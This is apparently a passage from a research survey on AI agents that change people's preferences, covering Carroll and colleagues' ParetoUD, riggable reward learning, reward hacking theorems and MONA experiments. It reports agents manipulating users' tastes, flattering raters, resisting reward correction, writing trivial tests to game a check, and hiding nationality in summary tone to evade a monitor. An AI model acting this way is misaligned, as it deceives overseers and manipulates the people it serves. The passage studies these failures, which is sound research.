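Pareto dominance compares policies by how much each person would like them. If the agent changes what someone likes, the result can depend on whether we use that person's tastes from before or after the change. In the earlier table with three stakeholders, neither the mixed feed nor the politics feed dominated the other, because the user's original tastes favoured the mixed feed. Suppose that after a month of politics the same user would value the politics feed at 12 and the mixed feed at 4. By these later tastes, the politics feed strongly dominates the mixed feed, but the user has those tastes only because the recommender showed them politics.

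### Each version of a person as a stakeholder

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues model this situation as a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Here the person also has a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as values, beliefs and moods. The agent's action at each step can change both the state of the world $s$ and the person's cognitive state, with probabilities

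$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Every $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which scores every step, including those at which the person is in a different state. A person can therefore have a view today about how an AI system should treat them if their values changed. The value of a policy to version $\theta$ of the person is the expected total of the scores that $R_\theta$ gives to all the steps.

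With these values, we can treat each version as a separate stakeholder who judges the whole course of events. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best for every version the agent could bring about.

Their main example is Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The two versions of Bob score each step like this:

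| Version of Bob | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, doing nothing is worth 100 to the natural Bob and −1,000 to the conspiracy theorist, while constant influence is worth −1,000 to the natural Bob and 1,000 to the conspiracy theorist. Each extra step of influence lowers the natural Bob's total by 110 and raises the conspiracy theorist's by 200, so whatever is better for one is worse for the other. Every policy is therefore on the Pareto frontier, and the dominance test rules out none of them. Under the weighted sums used earlier, doing nothing is best if the natural Bob has more than about 1.8 times the conspiracy theorist's weight, and constant influence is best if he has less.

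The other example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet, he will dislike the life and value each step of it at −10. Suppose he now values each of those steps at 10, and values his present life at 0 both before and after the change. Then he wants the encouragement now but will regret it later.

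### What the objectives recommend

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Four of them bear on path-specific constraints:

- *Initial reward* judges every step by the person's preferences at the start.
- *Natural shifts reward* judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the agent had done nothing.
- *Constrained real-time reward* judges each step by the person's actual preferences at that step, but allows only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would under inaction.
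- *ParetoUD* (for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) allows only policies that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction, and picks one that no other such policy dominates.

Carroll and colleagues liken natural shifts reward to Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective. If the designer uses a fixed state as the default, natural shifts reward becomes initial reward. Constrained real-time reward imposes a no-change constraint.

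The following are the optimal policies when Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious, with unconstrained real-time reward included for comparison.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing |
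| Real-time reward | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |

Real-time reward favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the system has at least three steps. The natural Bob scores the first step at −100, but the conspiracy theorist scores the next two at 100 each. The total is 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. The path-specific objective avoids this because Bob's preferences wouldn't have changed on their own.

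It does worse with Derek. The agent scores his life as a poet by the ambition he would have kept, so it encourages him to become one and leaves him unhappy at every step. It has no instrumental control incentive over his preferences, which change as a side effect of the life it leads him into. The agent's choice is unstable, but it is on the Pareto frontier because the ambitious Derek ranks a poet's life above everything else.

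Bob's protection also depends on where he starts. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, an agent using initial reward will keep him one, and will pull him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The natural shifts objective would let him recover if the agent worked out his natural development once, at the start. But if the agent works it out again before every decision, as it did in the ice-cream example, it always judges the next step by Bob's preferences at that moment and never stops.

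### Why so little is left besides inaction

Under the no-change constraint, inaction is often the only policy left, because few other policies reproduce the default distribution exactly. Under ParetoUD, vetoes lead to the same result. If a policy shows Bob conspiracy theories on $k$ of ten steps, its value to the natural Bob is $100 - 110k$, which is at least 100 only when $k = 0$. Derek as a poet would also veto any encouragement. When these vetoes leave only inaction, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

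The two objectives give different results when every version of a person wants the change. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could talk them into either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD permits either career. A no-change constraint on Taylor's preferences would leave Taylor stuck, which is strongly Pareto dominated when every version of Taylor is a stakeholder. Under a path-specific objective, the system would evaluate the options by the preferences Taylor has while still stuck, so it would choose a career, and either career is on the Pareto frontier.

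ParetoUD doesn't determine which career the agent picks, so it would allow an agent to steer everyone like Taylor into teaching because its owner runs a training college. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a rule from social choice theory might share the gains fairly between versions of a person.

It also counts the preferences of every version of a person that the agent could create, even if it never would. Suppose the agent could turn Taylor into someone who hated both careers. That version would prefer that Taylor stayed stuck, so ParetoUD would now permit only inaction. Giving an agent more ways to change people would therefore restrict how it could help them.

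How the designer defines inaction matters just as much. If Bob's feed was full of conspiracy theories before the system arrived, and the designer treats that feed as the default, the conspiracy theorist will veto every attempt to remove the theories, so ParetoUD will permit only the influence it ruled out before.

A policy can leave a person worse off even when all versions of that person prefer its outcome. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI system can get him to two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. All versions of Charlie think two units better than one, and ParetoUD permits the policy. But Charlie's reward as he lives through it falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries about dehydration and still misses his target. The anxious Charlie would be anxious whichever amount he drank, so the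 anxiety doesn't affect how he compares the two. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible, though an app that gets people to exercise by making them dislike their bodies would raise the same problem.

### Votes on moments that someone else lives through

ParetoUD never compares one version's numbers with another's. Real-time reward does, and this can lead to a choice that every version rejects. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the present version of a person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced version scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer the agent to do nothing. But over ten steps, the agent gets the most real-time reward by influencing the person nine times and then stopping:

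| Plan | Real-time reward | Value to the present version | Value to the influenced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Influence nine times, then stop | 185 | 5 | 205 |

The second plan is strongly dominated, and a no-change constraint would have prevented it. The agent gains by producing someone who gives everything a higher score. A defender of real-time reward might reply that this person really is better off, at 20 or more per step instead of 5. That reply works only if the two versions' scores are on the same scale, which is difficult to establish when the scores come from asking people. The versions could also exaggerate their scores. To stop a ten-step campaign, the natural Bob would have to claim that he loses more than 800 from the first conspiracy theory, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his own claims in response.

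But it isn't obvious that every version of a person deserves a say about every moment. Suppose an assistant makes a two-year plan for Maya, who loves the city now and will love the countryside next year whatever the assistant does. Maya now values a year in the city at 5 and a year in the countryside at 0. Next year she will reverse those values. At both times, she values a year in a small town at 4.

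| Plan | Each year judged by the Maya who lives it | Both years judged by either Maya |
|---|---|---|
| City, then countryside | 10 | 5 |
| Small town for both years | 8 | 8 |

Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both favour the city followed by the countryside. If the younger and older Maya each judge both years, that plan is strongly dominated. But most people in Maya's position would choose it, and the assistant hasn't influenced her. The younger Maya's low opinion of the countryside seems a poor reason to keep the older Maya from living there. So showing that a policy is dominated for every version of one person matters less than showing that it is dominated for separate people, unless each version has a good claim to judge the others' lives.

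Bob's natural self seems to have such a claim, since he is objecting to what the system would do to his mind. But Carroll and colleagues show that we can't tell who has one from the structure of the problem alone. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's numbers are the same, so any objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone needs a reason that goes beyond the numbers.

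The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing changes like these should weigh the utilities of their different selves. A designer could use this idea to favour the energised Diana and the natural Bob. If all the weights were positive, the agent's choice would also be on the frontier for those versions of Diana and Bob. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward, but warn that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. For example, once Bob became a conspiracy theorist, he would presumably choose weights that favoured conspiracy theorists.

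### Influence that people ask for

Suppose a student finds maths dull but wishes they enjoyed it. An hour of maths currently gives them 2 units of enjoyment and an hour of games gives 3, but after a month with a good tutor, an hour of maths would give 10. A no-change constraint with games as the default forbids the tutoring. A path-specific objective that counts enjoyment permits it but scores maths at its current 2 units, so the agent suggests games. The student would choose the tutor both now and afterwards, so both designs lead to a strongly dominated choice, whereas ParetoUD would select the tutor.

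The problem comes partly from how the designer measures reward. If the designer asked the student to score a month of tutoring as a whole, the student's wish to enjoy maths would count, and a path-specific objective could also choose the tutor. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such a wish only indirectly, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world but not changes from one reward function to another.

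Kanwal and Tran aim to extend Carroll and colleagues' approach. They say that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that influencing preferences is neither inherently bad nor avoidable. Schools and public health services shape preferences on purpose. Some preferences rest on false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran found that students' ideas about education changed once someone corrected their folk theories of learning. Other preferences reflect unequal circumstances, such as those of people who have learned to expect little. An agent that protected all these preferences from change would help preserve the harmful effects of those false beliefs and unequal circumstances.

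Addiction is a hard case for every objective that relies on a default. ParetoUD permits treating an addict who wants to quit, because the addict would approve and the recovered person presumably would too, but an addict who doesn't want to quit can veto treatment. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention, which they use to limit manipulation, is also insufficient when someone's preferences are already changing in a harmful way.

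*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, making this the most disliked trait in the survey. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. This is some evidence against unrequested influence, but it has little bearing on the student, who has already decided to learn maths and needs help to do it.

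### Why later approval proves little

If an agent may influence people for their own good, one option is to let them judge the result afterwards. Thaler and Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for government *nudges*, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses nudges that also change people's values. People may then approve of the nudge only because it changed what they value. A shorter version, *Nudging for Changing Selves*, points out that subliminal messaging or emotional blackmail could also pass the test if it left people happy with the outcome.

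An agent that maximises later approval would have a reason to use such methods. Carroll and colleagues include a *final reward* objective, which scores every step by the person's preferences at the end. A system with this objective turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if it has only one step, because Bob will then score that step at 100. With Derek, it encourages poetry on every step except the last. Derek is unhappy throughout, but by the end he is ambitious again and glad to have been a poet.

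Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because raters judge each response after reading it. A model can then earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. Over a long relationship, the model could also change what users want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for the process by which a system's own objectives become part of its users' preferences, so the system appears to serve their wishes.

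People may not notice when an agent changes their preferences. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated a set of options before and after talking to AI agents, some of which were manipulative. They rated the manipulative agents similarly to the neutral one on all three qualities they assessed. This suggests that a designer can't rely on satisfied users to detect manipulation, though it doesn't show that people would endorse the manipulation if they knew about it.

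As Carroll and colleagues describe it, Pettigrew's test requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends the idea to policies with many steps, and to versions of the person who never come into being. Requiring approval beforehand blocks the emotional blackmail, but it also lets tired Diana refuse a workout she would be glad of ten minutes later.

The 2025 paper *Moral Change or Noise?* separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from changes it might ignore. If someone's later answers reflect fuller deliberation, for example, the designer could give them more weight. If the answers just fluctuate, the designer could use a training method that tolerates noise. Either way, the designer needs to know why the preference changed and can't learn that from the new answers alone.

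Kanwal and Tran keep later approval but surround it with other conditions. Their rule of *reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person may be, by their final preferences, with what happened. Taken alone, it would accept Bob's conversion. They add the limits on total and sudden influence described earlier, and a rule of *epistemic integrity*, under which the system must not increase the expected error in any factual belief that shapes the person's preferences:

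$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is such a belief at time $t$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far it departs from the evidence. This rule can distinguish Bob from Diana, even though their numbers are identical, because the conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and a nudge to exercise doesn't have to give Diana any. But someone has to decide what the evidence supports, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. The rule also doesn't help with Derek, who knows that a poet's life won't make him happy and wants it anyway.

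## Do agents without the constraint do better?

A dominated choice counts against a constraint only if an agent without the constraint would choose better. The earlier comparisons were mostly with the best available policy, which an ordinary reward maximiser won't necessarily find. Leaving a causal path open can itself lead an agent to an action that is worse by every reward function it might end up with.

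### Asking the parent with the easier answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to maximise while they act. Its example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The banker goal is easier to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10, while the doctor goal gives 1. Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal.

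| Action | Goal the child adopts | Reward by the banker's goal | Reward by the doctor's goal | Reward the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | Banker | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | Doctor | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The child asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father is better on both goals. If the two reward functions are the stakeholders, the child's choice is strongly Pareto dominated. The same is true for any cost between 0 and 9.

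The delicate state here is the reward function. A path-specific objective would score both questions by the answer a default question would have produced. The child would then ask the father, regardless of which parent gave the default answer.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after each complete history $h$ of actions and observations. Let $e(h)$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected reward function

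$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother always produces the banker's goal and asking the father always produces the doctor's.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. The environment $\mu$ fixes how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's observations are only evidence about $\mu$:

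$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

For example, if the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour, either parent's answer reveals the same fact. (Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for something else, a setting in which no policy changes how a person's preferences would naturally develop.)

Now suppose that the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to say banker or doctor. The chance of ending up with the banker's goal is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's choice of parent decides the goal. No fact about that world can therefore determine which goal is right.

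Agents can exploit this gap. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half after the swap, but the agent makes it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A no-change constraint on the distribution of users' tastes had the same weakness: it allowed a campaign that reversed everyone's taste for farming posts.

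### What unriggable learning guarantees

A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if, from some point on, its best possible outcome is worse than another policy's worst possible outcome under every reward function the agent might learn. According to Proposition 6 in the paper, the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. In the career example, suppose the banker's goal had the same probability $q$ whichever parent the child asked. Asking the mother would be worth $9q$ and asking the father $10q + (1-q)$, which is always 1 more. In the actual example, the child asks the mother only because the choice of parent changes $q$.

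By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the rule that assigns labels to histories but changes the reward functions the labels stand for, while preserving weighted averages. Without the penalty for asking the mother, the child's process is riggable but harmless, since the two questions are equally good under either goal. Adding the penalty is a relabelling that makes the process harmful. So for every riggable process, some reward functions lead to a dominated choice. Because the theorem doesn't establish how common such reward functions are, it isn't a counterpart to the "almost always" result about fairness.

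Avoiding certain sacrifice is also a weaker requirement than Pareto efficiency, which compares expected values. Suppose two housemates share whatever drink an agent brings. One values tea at 10 and coffee at 0, the other has the opposite tastes, and both value water at 6. The agent learns whose taste to serve from a coin toss, so its learning is unriggable, and it expects a reward of 10 from bringing that person's favourite. Each housemate expects 5 from this policy but would get 6 from water. The policy is strongly Pareto dominated, but Proposition 6 doesn't rule it out, because each housemate sometimes gets 10.

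A sensible agent can produce the same numbers. If a single user wants either tea or coffee and the agent doesn't know which, it should ask and bring the right drink. Water would score higher on both reward functions only because each function would also be applied to the cases in which the user wants the other drink. Treating possible reward functions as stakeholders is reasonable when they belong to different people, but much less so when they are guesses about one person.

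### A robot between two parents

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Money lies one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until it asks a parent, the ordinary agent gives each function a weight of one half.

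A second agent uses a counterfactual reward, based on the answer it would have got by walking straight to the mother. The table gives each agent's average reward, taking the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
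| Always the same career, each equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother would say. The ordinary agent still walks to her and back before it takes the money, because the banker's reward counts in full only once she has answered. In the second case, the ordinary agent knows that either parent would say doctor, so it avoids both and takes the money. By its own calculation, this earns 4.9. In the third case, it asks the father because he is nearer. It expects 5.2, but it collects the wrong object whenever the parents disagree.

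The comparison treats the counterfactual agent's own reward as the correct one, which favours that agent. If the father were right instead, the result in the third row would reverse, with the ordinary agent getting 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The first row doesn't depend on who is right, since skipping the detour saves 0.4 under either reward function. It is also the only row in which the ordinary agent is certain to give up reward. In the second row, taking the money at once is optimal under the banker's reward function, so it is undominated if that function counts.

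Uninfluenceable learning also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. So the designer must settle a lot in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

### Objectives that change along the way

Current-reward-function optimisation, the method from the rocks-and-diamonds example, can leave an agent with no reason to resist a correction, but the agent doesn't prepare for one either. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks into the goal area for several steps, gets a new reward function, and then has to remove them to make room for diamonds. They call this behaviour *time-inconsistent*.

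The waste can amount to a dominated outcome. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can go home, worth 0, or buy a gym membership. If it buys the membership, exercising is worth 1 and going home is worth −1. The agent wants to buy and exercise, but once it has bought the membership it prefers to go home. If it doesn't foresee this, it ends up with −1. If it also minds the wasted fee after buying, going straight home would have been better by both its earlier and its later preferences.

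An agent that foresees the change can save the fee. It could do even better by making sure that it exercises. The equivalent for an AI system is to prevent the user from changing its reward function, which is why the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds example avoided the user when it took its own later actions into account. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

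Uninfluenceable learning avoids both problems, at least in principle. An agent that expects to learn more about its reward can plan for several possible rewards, which may make it more careful about side effects. But it also values information and might interrogate a user forcefully to get it. If it infers the intended reward directly, the designer must specify how users' feedback relates to what they want. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended reward.

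Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that uses uninfluenceable learning but plans as if nobody will change the learning process. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it causes trouble.

### Could anyone specify the better policy?

These comparisons assume that the agent has, or can learn, a reward function worth maximising. In the ice-cream example, pushing the person into the river dominated taking the long way when the person would enjoy a swim. An agent without the constraint would choose well there for the wrong reason, since it would also push someone who hated the water. The designer has to include the person's feelings in the reward to get the right choice in both cases. Designers call a state delicate partly because this is hard.

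*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a reward leaves out something the designer cares about. In its example, the designer of a recommender system cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

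Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and can't fall below zero.

| Stage or method | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Incomplete reward, part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Incomplete reward, fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Incomplete reward, diversity and well-being held fixed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

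The recommender at first raises the total, reaches the best possible state, and then continues until the total is lower than when it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is a general problem when large enough changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the designer's utility below any given level.

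They also prove that if the agent holds the omitted attributes fixed, any gain in its reward is also a gain for the designer. In the example, this rule leaves the recommender where it started, with a designer's total of 16. That total is dominated by the 20 that was available, but it is better than the 14.1 that the unconstrained recommender reaches.

The designer can get to 20 by changing the reward in steps. If the reward first covers only revenue and diversity, with everything else fixed, both scores move to 5. Doing the same for engagement and well-being then reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such steps leads to the best state under their assumptions, one of which is that the designer always knows how much each attribute currently matters. The designer never has to write one complete reward, but must be able to value diversity and well-being when the reward covers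 them.

An approximate value may not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a goal worth $M$ that the agent can reach only occasionally, because a long wait follows each visit. If the reward mistakenly gives $M/20$ for each step spent in a state that is only useful for reaching the goal, the agent stays there. With $M = 100$ and a wait of 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields an average of less than 0.1 per step, while staying yields 5.

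Skalse and colleagues proved a more general result about such errors in 2022. They call two reward functions *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one function ranks the first policy strictly higher and the other ranks the second strictly higher. If an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, two reward functions are not hackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem and proves a similar one for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. The second result also suggests a risk for path-specific agents, because their default values often come from a simulator.

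Neither theorem shows that an agent will do badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a hackable reward may lead to a good policy or a bad one. The two policies it misranks may be ones the agent would never choose, and Kaplow and Shavell's theorem has the same limitation. Skalse and colleagues' other theorem, as corrected in the 2026 paper, shows that when there are only finitely many policies, an imperfect but unhackable reward exists, except in a degenerate case.

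Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, do derive a loss in the policy the agent chooses. Their agent divides limited effort between aspects of quality, only some of which the designer measures. Suppose two aspects are equally important, and effort $e$ on either produces quality $\sqrt{e}$. If the agent gives half its weight to the designer's true aims and half to an evaluation that covers only the first aspect, it puts 80 of its 100 units of effort into that aspect. Total quality is then 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an even split.

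Under the same formula, rewarding the measured aspect less could help. If the evaluation gives it a tenth as much weight, the split is about 55 to 45 and total quality almost reaches the maximum. This works only because the agent already shares some of the designer's aims. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, draws a similar lesson from research on firms, where strong financial incentives can do so much harm that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all.

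### Efficient, given what people will reveal

In economics, a policy can look dominated only because the comparison ignores what people know and have reason to reveal. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a seller who values an object at either \$0 or \$80 and a buyer who values it at either \$20 or \$100. The two values are equally likely for each person, and each knows only their own. Both can gain from a trade unless the seller's value is \$80 and the buyer's is \$20.

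If a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values and sets a price halfway between them, a seller who values the object at \$0 expects \$30 from telling the truth and \$45 from claiming \$80. To make honesty worthwhile, the mediator has to let some good trades fail. Under one of the best plans, a trade that would benefit both people fails to happen one time in twelve, yet no other plan that gives people a reason to be honest offers both of them a higher expected profit.

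Myerson calls such a plan *incentive efficient*, following Holmstrom and Myerson's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983). The comparison is still with every feasible alternative, but a plan is feasible only if people have reason to follow it.

Suppose the person on the path would enjoy a swim on half of all days ($w = 2$) and hate it on the others ($w = -11$). The agent can tell which kind of day it is, but the designer can't.

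| Rule | Owner's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long way | 1 | 0 |
| Always push | 10 | −4.5 |
| Push only when the person would enjoy it | 5.5 | 1 |

The third rule strongly dominates the first. But if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the ice cream, and whether it may push depends on its own report about the person, it will always report that the person would enjoy a swim. The third rule then turns into the second. None of the rules the designer can bring about dominates always taking the long way, even if the designer randomises.

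This differs from calling a constrained agent efficient on the grounds that it chose the best option its constraint allowed. The designer chose that constraint and could drop it, but it would still be hard to find out what the person wants. Anyone who defends a constraint this way has to show that the better rule is unavailable, which it might not be if, for example, the designer could ask the person directly. Incentive efficiency also doesn't guarantee agreement, since Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone may reject an incentive-efficient rule.

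### When better measurement would help

Better information can make the dominating policy feasible. Holmström explains that an extra signal improves an incentive contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. Even a very noisy signal can be worth using, because the contract can make pay depend on it only slightly.

In the ice-cream example, the useful signal would be about the person. Suppose the agent may push only when a thermometer reads hot, and that 90% of the time the thermometer correctly indicates whether the person would enjoy a swim. The owner then averages 5.5 and the person 0.35, so the rule strongly dominates always taking the long way. At 80% accuracy, the person would average −0.3 and the rule would no longer dominate. The accuracy threshold is about 85%. A weak signal isn't enough because the agent, unlike an employer, can't compensate the person for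 mistakes.

The designer also doesn't need a complete description of what people value. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single score can perfectly capture the ranking needed for a particular task, even though it leaves out much of what people care about. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. For a preference as simple as whether someone minds stepping aside, methods like these could make a path-specific objective unnecessary.

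They would help less with political opinions, because a designer who could measure a user's views perfectly might still be unwilling to say which views the recommender should encourage.

Better measurement also has to be hard for the agent to manipulate. In Wang and Huang's model, measuring every aspect of quality removes the problem, as long as the agent can't affect the measurements. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, possibly faster than the designer can improve the evaluation. An agent that could warm the thermometer would push people into the river on cold days too, unless its objective gave it no credit for the readings that resulted from warming it.

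## What have experiments measured about the cost?

Experiments on constrained agents usually report one score for how well the agent did its task and another for how often it misbehaved. To detect Pareto dominance, a researcher would also need to know how everyone affected by the agent fared, and how they would have fared under other policies it could have followed. No published experiment seems to have been designed to do this, but some are described in enough detail for a reader to work out part of the answer.

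### The 2022 recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated population of recommenders, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a recommender saw a sample of users and chose an article type for each. Users who clicked became more loyal, meaning more likely to appear in later samples. Users also became slightly more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. Each recommender learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst.

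Under ordinary training, the recommenders gradually encouraged predictable users to visit more and to develop even more predictable tastes. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty, since a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They used a path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy. Three versions of the score used different stand-ins for users' tastes: their initial tastes, a rule that slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

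Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, without meaningful loss of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before, and calculating the score added less than 15% to training time. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which in this simulation is enough to strengthen their tastes. An older method, which moves recommenders between groups of users at every step, reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. It later made the recommenders more accurate, and drift ended up higher.

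Someone who cares about accuracy and dislikes drift would prefer the path-specific recommenders to the ordinary ones. However, the simulation has no score for whether users are better or worse off with their new tastes, because Farquhar and colleagues, as designers, don't know what desirable behaviour towards preferences would be. So the experiment can't show whether another recommender would have been better for both the platform and its users.

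### Agents that plan one step ahead

*MONA* compares its agent, trained on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

In one, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they are thorough. The ordinary agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. This earned a high reward, but the code did badly on the researchers' own tests. The MONA agent earned less reward and wrote better code. If the only stakeholder is someone who wants working code, the constraint was an improvement. (The researchers had told both agents to act like bad programmers, to leave room for training to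 improve them, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.)

In another environment, a language model summarises each loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any reference to it. The model then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time, because the correct decision is to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

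The MONA agent reached roughly that ceiling. The ordinary agent went above it by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which described English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones. The monitor almost never penalised it. When the researchers switched only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

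We can use this set-up to check for dominance. Suppose every applicant wants a loan and the lender's interest is the reward. Half of the applicants are Welsh, and the way the researchers generated the data implies the following averages:

| Rule | Lender's reward | Welsh applicants accepted | English applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow only (close to the MONA agent) | 0.4 | 70% | 30% |
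| Nationality only | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| All Welsh applicants, and English ones with good cash flow | 0.7 | 100% | 30% |

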